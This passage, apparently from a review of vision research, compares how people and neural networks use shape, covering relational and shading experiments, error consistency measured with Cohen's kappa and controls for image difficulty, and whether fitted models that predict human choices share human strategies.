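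In a relational variant, one line moved from above the line it joined to below it, or the reverse. The rest of the object stayed the same, so the new image overlapped heavily with the original. In a pixel variant, two lines moved further, so the image overlapped less with the original, but every line kept the same relations to the others.

| Altered object | Overlap with the original | Relations between lines | How often people mistook it for the original | How often networks did |
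|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational variant | Greater | One changed | Rarely | Often |
| Pixel variant | Smaller | Unchanged | Often | Often |

The experiments tested whether people judge shape by overall similarity or by relations. If people had compared the images point by point, they should have confused the original with the relational variant more often than with the other variant. In all five experiments, they confused it with the relational variant less often. When Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of objects, the networks confused both variants with the original, even after explicit training on such relations. Bowers and colleagues suggest that networks may need additional mechanisms to encode relations as people do.

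In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues tested one explanation for people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. These relations might be so useful for telling objects apart that any system that learns to classify enough objects becomes sensitive to them. They examined the internal representations of CNNs trained on large sets of objects and did not find the human sensitivity. For CNNs trained with labels, this is evidence against the explanation, but the training used for DINOv2 or SigLIP might produce a different result.

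A high anagram score would not be enough to show that a network uses shape the way people do. The network could learn that elephants have a certain overall layout without representing "above" as a relation that can hold between any two parts. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test examines the configuration of whole objects and does not directly test how networks build objects from parts.

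### Shading and unusual views

In 2026, Baker and colleagues tested how much it matters that silhouettes lack shading. They took 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, rendered each from 12 directions, and covered every view with 100 different textures. In one version the texture followed the object's shading and shadows, and in the other it filled a flat silhouette.

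The five networks tested were a standard ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to rely less on texture, and two kinds of transformer. On average, the networks named the shape in 35% of the flat images and 46% of the shaded ones, while their texture answers fell from 27% to 19%. Part of the texture preference in earlier experiments may therefore have come from images that removed useful information about shape. But 125 students did much better than the networks, naming the shape in 87% of the flat images and 92% of the shaded ones.

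The students were told to name the shape, while the networks simply classified each image. These instructions can't explain the whole difference in results, because even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer, the networks would have scored only about 62% on the flat images.

A system might perform better with shading because shading helps it work out an object's three-dimensional structure, or just because shading makes the image look more like familiar ones. Baker and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing typical views, from the front or side, with unusual views from behind. An outline seen from behind may not reveal an object's structure, so a system that infers structure from shading should benefit most from shading in those views. A system that matches images to familiar ones should benefit at least as much from shading in typical views, which it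 has seen more often.

In a second experiment, with 131 students, shading raised accuracy on unusual views from 85% to 94% but made no significant difference on typical views (95% with and without it). Shading raised the networks' accuracy by about 12 percentage points on typical views and 8 on unusual ones. Baker and colleagues concluded that people use shading to infer structure, while networks treat it as another surface cue.

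This conclusion depends on a comparison that is biased towards showing a larger improvement on unusual views in people. People already named 95% of the flat images from typical views correctly, so they had almost no room to improve on those. The networks had plenty of room to improve on both kinds of view.

Baker and colleagues also retrained a ViT on shaded images from typical views, changing only its last layer. The table compares the ViT's percentage accuracy with the students'.

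| Observer | Typical, flat | Typical, shaded | Unusual, flat | Unusual, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 95 | 85 | 94 |
| Retrained ViT | 86 | 98 | 78 | 92 |

Like people, the ViT now benefited slightly more from shading on unusual views. Its earlier layers had not changed, so this pattern did not require a new way of extracting shape. Either the ViT could already extract some three-dimensional structure, or the pattern is not a reliable sign that a system does so.

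When Baker and colleagues retrained all of the ViT's layers, it was at least 97% accurate in every condition, including flat images from unusual views. They argue that flat outlines therefore contain enough information for a system that matches images, and that people must benefit from shading for another reason. However, the ViT had trained on other views of the same 100 models, so it may have learned their particular outlines, which the students had no comparable chance to do.

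Networks may judge three-dimensional shape better if they are trained on several views of the same scene. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks that learned from sequences of views together with information about the viewer's movement. They matched the accuracy of 350 people on a test of three-dimensional shape without being trained on it, whereas standard networks do much worse than people. This weakens any claim that current networks cannot judge three-dimensional shape as accurately as people, but equal accuracy does not show that they infer structure in the same way.

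### Features that people fail to learn

A system's use of shape also depends on what it can learn. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort new objects into five categories. The objects were made of coloured patches, grouped into segments that together formed a shape. Each category had its own shape and one other distinguishing feature, such as a patch of a certain colour in a certain place.

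After training, the researchers tested four kinds of image: those with both features from the same category, those with a shape from one category and the other feature from another, those with only the shape, and those with only the other feature. When the features conflicted, they counted the shape's category as correct. The strategies they wanted to distinguish would produce different patterns of accuracy.

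| What the learner uses | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Other feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| The other feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

This is more informative than a conflict test alone, because it also shows whether a learner knows the cue it doesn't follow. Each experiment had 25 participants. When the second feature was the location of a patch, the colour of a segment or the average size of the patches, people's results matched the first row. With shape removed, they were right 20–24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they had apparently learned nothing about the other feature. The network learned something about shape in these experiments, but followed the other feature when the two conflicted.

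Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less useful by having it indicate the category in only 80% of the training images, while the other feature did so in all of them. The network came to rely almost entirely on the other feature. People still used shape, and their accuracy remained at chance without it.

Colour was an exception, which shows that people can use something other than shape. When the whole object had a distinctive colour, 13 of the 25 participants relied on colour and 12 on shape. When colour became the more reliable cue, the number relying on shape fell to seven.

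Further experiments suggest that a preference for shape only partly explains the human results. Malhotra and colleagues removed the informative shapes and trained new participants on one remaining feature. Participants reached 99% accuracy with overall colour and 52% with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment colour and patch location. The network learned all four features. People still could not learn segment colour or patch location when the researchers told them which feature to use, showed them examples and tripled the viewing time to three seconds. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that these two features demand too much working memory.

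### Different strategies or different histories?

People and the network clearly used different information in these experiments, so they had different strategies for this task. The reason is less clear, but it may be their different experience. The participants had lived in a world where shape is a good guide to what things are, while the network had learned from ImageNet.

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether this history explains the difference by repeating the experiment with a ResNet-50 that had been trained on repainted photographs and had a strong shape bias. It still learned to use the other feature when that feature was more predictive, even with all but the last of its 50 layers fixed. Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that training history does not explain the difference, contrary to Hermann and colleagues' suggestion.

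The experiment shows that this kind of training gives a network only a fragile preference for shape, but it is weaker evidence about learning histories in general. The fixed layers preserved the network's features, but the last layer, which was free to change, determines how much each feature counts towards an answer. If the fixed features included colour and location, the network could start to use them without losing any of its sensitivity to shape. Training on repainted photographs is also a poor substitute for the years children spend handling objects and learning their names.

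Other research gives past experience a larger role. *Computational origins of shape perception* simulated how shape perception develops by training general-purpose learning systems on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks. By removing different parts of that experience, the researchers found that the systems learned about shape mainly from varied views that followed one another in time. ImageNet consists of separate photographs, so a network trained on it gets no such sequences.

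Malhotra and colleagues accept that their participants may have acquired a shape bias early in life, and note that intensive teaching of new categories can produce one in very young children. But they argue that a good model must also explain why people keep this bias when another feature works better. People's richer history might partly explain this, as might limits on memory. In the experiment where people knew which feature to use, they had 300 training trials, whereas the network could go through its training images repeatedly. The network also had no limit comparable to people's on how many features it could track at once.

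## What does it show when a network makes the same errors as people?

Most of the results so far are averages over many images. Two observers can have the same shape bias, or lose the same amount of accuracy when texture disappears, and still differ on individual images. A stricter comparison is to check which images each observer gets wrong. The psychologist David Green argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict responses to single stimuli as well as averages. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann applied this idea to neural networks with a measure called error consistency, which is now the standard way to compare the mistakes of people and networks.

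### Why errors are more informative than successes

Observers with different strategies, such as the outline and texture classifiers, can all succeed on ordinary photographs, so a correct answer rules out very few strategies. Errors are more informative because different strategies fail on different images. An observer that relies on outlines will struggle when a blanket covers most of a cat, while one that relies on fur will struggle when the picture is out of focus.

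A person and a network also agree whenever both are right. If each names 95 of 100 photographs correctly, they must agree on at least 90, even if they have no errors in common (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*). A useful measure therefore has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and the images must be hard enough for both to make mistakes.

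### Calculating error consistency

Suppose that a person names 90 of 100 images correctly and a network names 80, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens on 80 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80.

If their errors were independent, two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right with probability p₁p₂ and both be wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives the agreement to expect by chance:

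chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be if agreement were perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A κ of 1 means the observers get exactly the same images right and wrong. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent observers would, and a negative κ means they agree less.

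Observers with unequal accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. In the example, the person is right on ten more images than the network, so they must disagree on at least ten, and their agreement can't exceed 0.90. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62, even if the network makes an error on every image the person gets wrong. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however many errors the other makes.

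### The first comparisons

Geirhos compared CNNs with the ten people from the cue-conflict experiment. An answer counted as correct if it matched the image's shape. The average values of κ on these images included the following.

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

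CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, and its designers had presented it as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. By this measure, it behaved almost like an ordinary ResNet-50 and no more like a person than ResNet-50 did.

CNNs agreed with one another more than people did. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports the average agreement between pairs of CNNs on the study's three kinds of altered image as 0.62 for conflict images, 0.48 for line drawings and 0.67 for silhouettes. The highest value for any pair was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with quite different designs. Geirhos concluded that CNNs use strategies fairly similar to one another's and very likely different from people's.

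He also compared networks trained with different amounts of repainted photographs and found that those with a higher shape bias made more human-like errors on the conflict images.

| Shape bias (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5 | 0.066 |
| 21.4 | 0.068 |
| 34.7 | 0.098 |
| 81.4 | 0.195 |

Some of the rise in κ may be a consequence of the scoring. Shape answers counted as correct, so when a network gives more of them, its accuracy also gets closer to people's, which makes a higher κ possible. The rise may therefore not be fully independent evidence that using shape brings a network closer to people.

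Unequal accuracies also explain much of the gap between people and networks. The published accuracies for ResNet-50 and for people, averaged over the ten participants, imply these limits on κ:

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

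On line drawings, a κ close to zero was almost unavoidable. On conflict images, ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 was more than half of the maximum possible. The large difference in accuracy between people and the network is evidence that they used the conflict images differently, but the shape bias had already shown this, and κ adds little. Silhouettes are a better test because the accuracies are closer. CNNs that were more accurate on ImageNet made somewhat more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on conflict images or line drawings.

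### More people and more networks

The 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, recorded 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and compared their results with those of 52 networks. The best networks of the time matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still made different errors from people.

More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on 12 of the image sets, such as noisy and rotated images, but accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, conflict images and blurred images). The limit on κ may explain part of this pattern. People were more accurate than the networks on those five sets, so a better network was also closer to human accuracy. On the 12 sets, the networks were already more accurate than people, so further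 improvement widened the gap.

CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, came closest to people in error consistency. The amount of data can't be the whole reason, because Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but did poorly on error consistency.

The follow-up also suggests why networks agree so much with one another. Networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcuts. If so, two networks with the same design but different training images should agree less than two networks with different designs and the same training images. The results fit this prediction, as a ResNet-50 trained on photographs agreed less with a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs than with VGG-16, a different kind of CNN trained on the same photographs. Networks can therefore make the same errors because they were trained on the same data.

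### When networks favour the same answers

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the responses to line drawings and found two distortions in κ. Unequal accuracy lowered κ between people and networks. The way researchers had converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 16 categories raised κ between networks, because it made the networks strongly favour some categories over others.

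Such a bias can produce a high κ by itself. In an extreme case, two networks answer "clock" to every drawing in a set of 160 line drawings, ten from each category. Both are right on the ten clocks and wrong on the other 150 drawings, so their κ is 1 even if they have nothing else in common.

Qian and colleagues propose a measure, decision variable correlation, that avoids both problems. It assumes that an observer decides between two categories, such as cats and dogs, by weighing the evidence on a continuous scale. They estimate each image's position on this scale from a network's internal activity, using the straight-line boundary that best separates the categories. They do the same with recordings from neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, then correlate the two sets of positions. Shifting the point at which an observer switches from "cat" to "dog" changes its answers and accuracy, but not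 this correlation.

The data came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and each of 43 ImageNet-trained networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys. When Qian and colleagues calculated κ on the same data, with decisions read from the neurons and the networks in the same way, they obtained these averages:

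| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.22 |
| Two networks | 0.23 |
| A network and a monkey | 0.13 |

The networks no longer agreed with one another much more than the two monkeys did, so the very high agreement between CNNs in the earlier work seems to have come in large part from the conversion of labels. A gap between the networks and the monkeys remained. These results are only indirect evidence about people, since they come from about 100 neurons in each monkey, and the monkeys looked at the images without having to classify them.

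### How precise is a κ?

A few images can change κ considerably. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, measure the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. For an experiment with 100 images, a program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For the example with a κ of 0.23, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0 to 0.46. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.30.

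To plan experiments, researchers also need artificial data with a known κ. Klein and colleagues generate such data by imagining that one observer copies a share c of the other's results and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, they agree on all the copied trials and on a chance proportion of the rest:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance agreement

Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = c. So a κ of 0.3 between equally accurate observers is the value we would get if one copied 30% of the other's results.

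When the accuracies differ, κ is c multiplied by a correction factor that depends on who copies whom. In the example, κ would be 0.23 if the network copied a third of the person's results, or if the person copied 19% of the network's. The correction factor is 1 when the copied observer is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore see an advantage in images that people get right about half the time, because κ then means the same thing for every network, whatever its accuracy. They ask for less in practice, recommending at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

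They then recalculated the results of the 2021 follow-up with confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, and a CLIP ViT still came first among the networks. The order of the rest was less certain. Rankings from resampled data had an average correlation of 0.88 (Kendall's tau) with the original ranking, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order, but every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, a CLIP ViT also had the highest error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. Showing that one network makes slightly more human-like errors than another therefore takes much more data than most studies have collected.

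### Recent models on silhouettes

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* compared 45 models with the ten people from the original silhouette experiment, using 80 of the 160 silhouettes as test images. Vision-language models received a list of the 16 categories and answered in words. For networks that only turn images into features, Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes to work out each category's typical features. This method improves on the old conversion of labels. ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.54 in 2020.

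People's average accuracy was 0.719, and their average κ with one another was 0.489. The table shows some of the models, including all four that reached the human κ.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.315 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
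| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but 30 of those had a lower κ than people have with one another. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how human-like its errors were. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have similar accuracies but very different κ values.

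The old claim that networks agree with people barely more than chance no longer holds, at least for silhouettes. Whether any model has fully matched human consistency is less clear. Each score comes from only 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. With 45 models tested on a noisy measure, the highest scores are likely to include some luck. Athreya and Malladi themselves describe the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as parity with people. Individual participants' κ with the rest of the group also varied widely, from 0.313 to 0.616, so even ResNet-50 agreed with the group about as well as the least typical person did.

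Another weakness of the silhouettes as a test of strategy is that the participants saw each one only briefly. Some of their errors probably came from haste, which can't cause a model's errors. The result also may not extend beyond silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi tested how the models group colours and objects too, and a model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another.

### Comparing images of similar difficulty

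Studies often average κ over mild and severe distortions, although a model might resemble people on one and not on the other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted the images from the 2021 follow-up by how difficult people found them. They converted each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculated for each condition:

difficulty score = (mean log odds for the altered images − mean log odds for unaltered images) / (standard deviation of log odds for unaltered images)

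For example, accuracies of 0.95 on unaltered images and 0.80 on blurred ones have log odds of about 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. A noise level with the same score counts as equal in difficulty to the blur, although the images look different.

The scores fell into four groups, from images about as easy as unaltered photographs to images that people recognised only at chance level. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group because errors on unrecognisable images provide little evidence about strategy. For the moderately and severely difficult groups, they combined error consistency with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong answer, and divided the result by the agreement between people.

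CNNs' errors were more human-like than ViTs' on moderately difficult images but less human-like on severely difficult ones. An average over all the images would have hidden this reversal. Models trained on images and text made fairly human-like errors at both levels of difficulty, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. These were older models, such as CLIP, so the result doesn't contradict Athreya and Malladi's.

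CNNs' success on moderately difficult images is surprising if they rely on texture and people rely on shape. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may use texture more when an image is slightly degraded. Alternatively, the same images may preserve both cues, so that observers with different strategies succeed and fail on the same images. Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to fail on the same moderately difficult images as each other, which suggests that these errors depend more on the image than on the observer.

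### A shared strategy or hard images?

If errors depend mostly on the image, two observers can share many of them without sharing a strategy. For example, in a set of images that is half easy and half hard, a person and a network might each get 95% of the easy images and 35% of the hard ones right, with their errors independent within each half.

| Images | Accuracy of each | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
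|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Hard half | 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 |
| All images | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.545 | 0.40 |

A κ of 0.40 is higher than the average for two people on the conflict images, yet here it comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard images. The formula for chance agreement assumes that an observer is equally likely to fail on every image, and real images are never like that. Athreya and Malladi show that their κ can also be written in this form:

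κ = 2 × covariance(model is right, share of people who are right) / (1 − chance agreement)

The covariance is high when the model succeeds on images that most people get right and fails on those that most people get wrong. So κ measures whether the same images are difficult for the model and for people. Athreya and Malladi accept that a high κ does not imply a human-like mechanism.

There is good evidence that image difficulty produces much of the agreement between networks. Meding and colleagues varied the design and training of CNNs in many ways, and κ stayed at around 0.7. They then compared 11 very different networks, including a ViT, a BagNet and CLIP. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the ImageNet test images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. Without these images, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero.

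Their method exaggerates the fall, because removing images on which the networks agree necessarily lowers agreement on the rest. With only two networks, only disagreements would remain. The effect is weaker with 11, but it would be better to judge an image's difficulty using networks other than the two being compared.

People seem to find the same images difficult. In another of their experiments, people saw one image that CNNs always got right and one that they always got wrong, and picked out the harder one 81.4% of the time. This does not prove that people would misclassify the same images, but a study of skin disease comes closer. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained several CNNs to diagnose skin conditions and looked for images that all of them got wrong. To test whether there were more of these than expected by chance, they randomly shuffled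 each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors the same.

Such a test can show that errors coincide, but not why. Cino and colleagues therefore gave six experienced dermatologists 190 of the difficult images and 80 that all the networks had diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis, also measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on the easier images and 0.08 on the difficult ones, and they agreed less with one another on the difficult images. Poor image quality, which would affect any observer, caused at least some of the failures that the networks and dermatologists shared, although the dermatologists rejected only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate.

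Mistakes in the answer key can also make two observers' errors look similar, because both are marked wrong when they give the right answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key after 15 language models made similar errors in estimating quantities. The key had doubtful answers for about 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of the similarity.

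### Controlling for difficulty

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how hard each image is for other observers. They can then calculate how often two observers would agree if image difficulty were the only thing their errors had in common, and use that figure in place of the usual chance agreement. In the invented example, this means calculating κ separately for the easy and hard halves, and the apparent consistency disappears. If the person and the network had instead agreed on 70% of the hard images, where difficulty alone predicts 54.5% agreement, κ for that half would have been 0.34, and difficulty could not have explained the extra agreement.

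Studies of language models already compare the agreement between models with an expected baseline. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often the two should give the same wrong answer to a question, and takes this as the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) fits a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement between language models disappeared once the baseline included difficulty.

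When comparing a network with people, the choice of other observers matters, because an image can be hard for one strategy and easy for another. Severe blur removes information that everyone needs, while a blanket over a cat's outline mainly hinders observers that rely on shape. If all the other observers used shape, the blanket would count as general difficulty, and the control would remove the agreement that indicates a shared use of shape. If they all used texture, the control would miss the difficulty the blanket causes. The group should include observers known to use different information, such as BagNets and networks trained on repainted photographs. If a network still agrees with people on images that this varied group finds equally hard, it probably shares something with people that the others lack. Agreement between pairs of people needs the same correction to remain a fair standard.

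The comparisons between people and networks described above do not fully control for the difficulty of each image. Athreya and Malladi's κ does not adjust for how hard individual silhouettes are. Xu and colleagues match whole conditions, but the images within a condition still vary in difficulty. It is therefore unknown how much of the human-level consistency of the best recent models would remain under a full control.

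Researchers could also compare which wrong answers the observers give. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a clock, error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) objects that this overestimates similarity. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) draws a comparison with an exam, where the wrong answers two students share may reveal how the students reached them. It proposes calculating chance-corrected agreement on only the images that both observers get wrong.

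When a network gives the same wrong answer as people, that is stronger evidence of a shared strategy than when both simply get the same image wrong, but it needs a control too. Xu and colleagues found that a distortion can make an image resemble one particular wrong category, and then many observers will give that answer whatever their strategy.

A low κ between a network and people can count against a shared strategy, even if it is not near zero, provided that their accuracies are similar, there are enough trials and people agree with one another much more. A shared strategy does not require a κ near 1, since even two people reached only 0.33 on the conflict images and 0.49 on the silhouettes.

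A high κ that survives the control is evidence that a network and people depend on some of the same information. It doesn't show whether they use that information in the same way, because different procedures can give identical answers. For example, two numbers can be added by carrying digits or by counting up, with the same result. A network fitted to human choices could likewise learn to repeat people's errors without following the steps that led to them.

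## Is accurate prediction of human behaviour evidence of a shared strategy?

A network with high error consistency predicts fairly well which images people will get wrong. Many researchers go further, fitting networks to human responses and treating the one that predicts them best as the best account of how people produce them. Whether this is justified depends on how likely a network with a different strategy would be to predict the responses accurately.

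### How much a match is worth

Suppose that a network's responses match people's on some test. Bayes' rule shows how far this should change the odds that the two share a strategy:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | shared strategy) / P(match | different strategy)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, even a perfect match is no evidence of a shared strategy.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a network recognises animals by their outlines, as people do, and an 80% chance that it uses texture. In a test with ordinary photographs, the network matches people if it is about as accurate as they are. In a test with conflict images, it matches people if it names the shape in at least 90% of them. The probabilities of a match in this table are invented.

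| Test | P(match), shared strategy | P(match), different strategy | Likelihood ratio | Chance of shared strategy after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 20% | 11% |
| Conflict images | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 91% | 5% |

Any competent classifier passes the test with ordinary photographs, so passing it barely changes the probability of a shared strategy. Passing the test with conflict images raises that probability from 20% to 91%.

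More tests on ordinary photographs add little evidence, because a texture classifier that passes on one set will nearly always pass on the others. The ratio of 1.02 would grow to about 8 over 100 sets only if the results were independent.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which other strategies the network might use. Suppose that a network whose strategy differs from people's has a 50% chance of looking only for local features such as pointed ears, and that networks of this kind match people on the conflict images as often as a network that uses the whole outline. The probability of a match under a different strategy is then the average of 0.02 and 0.80, or 0.41. The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to about 2, and a match raises the chance of a shared strategy only to 33%.

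The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. On her account, agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. A test is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. In the example, the ordinary photographs would expose a texture strategy 4% of the time and the conflict images 98%.

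### Twenty models and one source

Researchers often fit a mapping from a network's features to human responses, which makes a match easier to obtain. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether prediction accuracy can still identify the right model after such fitting.

They used 4.5 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a participant saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. To predict these choices, Avitan and Golan took 20 vision models with varied architectures and training, and extracted each model's features for every photograph from its final layer. They multiplied the features by a table of weights, W, which can strengthen, weaken or mix them. The similarity S of two photographs is the sum of the products of their transformed features. For photographs a, b and c, the probability of choosing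 a is:

P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The model is thus likely to choose a photograph if the other two are similar. For example, if the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 0.5 for the cat and a car, and 0 for the dog and the car, then with T = 1 the model chooses the car with a probability of about 74%.

The value T controls how random the choices are. People often disagree on this task, and the majority answer of other participants predicts a person's choice only 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T for each model so that its simulated choices varied as much as people's.

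With the weights fitted, several models predicted people almost as well as this disagreement allows, and no single model did significantly better than all the others. The real data therefore could not show which model was right. Avitan and Golan turned to model recovery, in which researchers simulate data from a known model and check whether their analysis identifies it:

1. They chose one of the 20 fitted models as the source and used it to simulate choices.
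2. They fitted all 20 models to the simulated choices from scratch, as if the choices had come from people.
3. They tested the models on choices about new images and counted a success if the source predicted them best.

The analysis was run 30 times for each of the 20 sources at each amount of data. Guessing would identify the correct source 5% of the time. With a few thousand simulated choices for fitting, the analysis succeeded less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million choices, it succeeded less than 80% of the time.

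The failures followed a pattern, in which one model, a CLIP ResNet-50, often predicted the choices better than the model that had produced them. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not improve recovery, so differences in that number did not explain the failures. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, recovery fell to about 70%. In this larger set, they also tried to identify only the source model's type. They correctly identified its kind of training 73.7% of the time and its architecture (convolutional network or transformer) 70.3% of the time.

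### Why fitting hides differences

A small invented example shows how fitting can make different models agree. Networks A and B each have one feature for shape and one for texture. The shape feature is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and the texture feature is +1 for fur and −1 for elephant skin. Network A multiplies the shape feature by 3, while network B multiplies the texture feature by 3. The sums of products give these similarities:

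| Pair of images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with fur, cat with elephant skin | 8 | −8 |
| Cat with fur, elephant with fur | −8 | 8 |
| Cat with elephant skin, elephant with fur | −10 | −10 |

Network A pairs the two cats and makes the elephant the odd one out. Network B pairs the two furry animals and makes the cat with elephant skin the odd one out.

Suppose people choose the elephant. Fitting can multiply network B's shape feature by 3 and divide its texture feature by 3, which gives it the same features as network A. The two networks then make the same predictions for every image, so testing them on new images can't reveal the difference either. The fitted version of network B predicts shape-based choices, although the original network gives more weight to texture.

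If network B's features contained no information about shape, fitting weights to them could not add it. An accurate fit therefore shows that a network's features contain information that can predict people's choices, but it does not show that the network uses this information as people do.

Avitan and Golan found signs of this process in the real models. In all 20 models, fitting moved the similarities between images closer to those in a model built directly from human judgments. Models were harder to identify as the source if fitting changed them most or if their fitted features varied along many independent dimensions.

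Avitan and Golan also tested two methods with restricted weights, one that could strengthen or weaken features but not mix them, and one with no fitting at all. More flexible fitting predicted people better but identified the source less often. A researcher who selects a method only for its accuracy would therefore choose the one that identifies the source least often.

The exact recovery rates apply only to this task and this set of models. Recovery of nearly 80% is far above chance, so predictive accuracy is still evidence about the source. But the simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates. When the source is a human mind, one candidate will still predict best even though probably none of them is correct.

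Avitan and Golan suggest using images on which the models disagree. This would make a model with a different strategy less likely to match human behaviour, as the conflict images do in the first example.

### Controlled experiments or prediction benchmarks

The same issue underlies a dispute that Bowers and colleagues began with *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They argued that current deep networks account for almost no findings in psychology, despite strong claims that they successfully model human object recognition. Much of the support for those claims came from prediction benchmarks such as Brain-Score.

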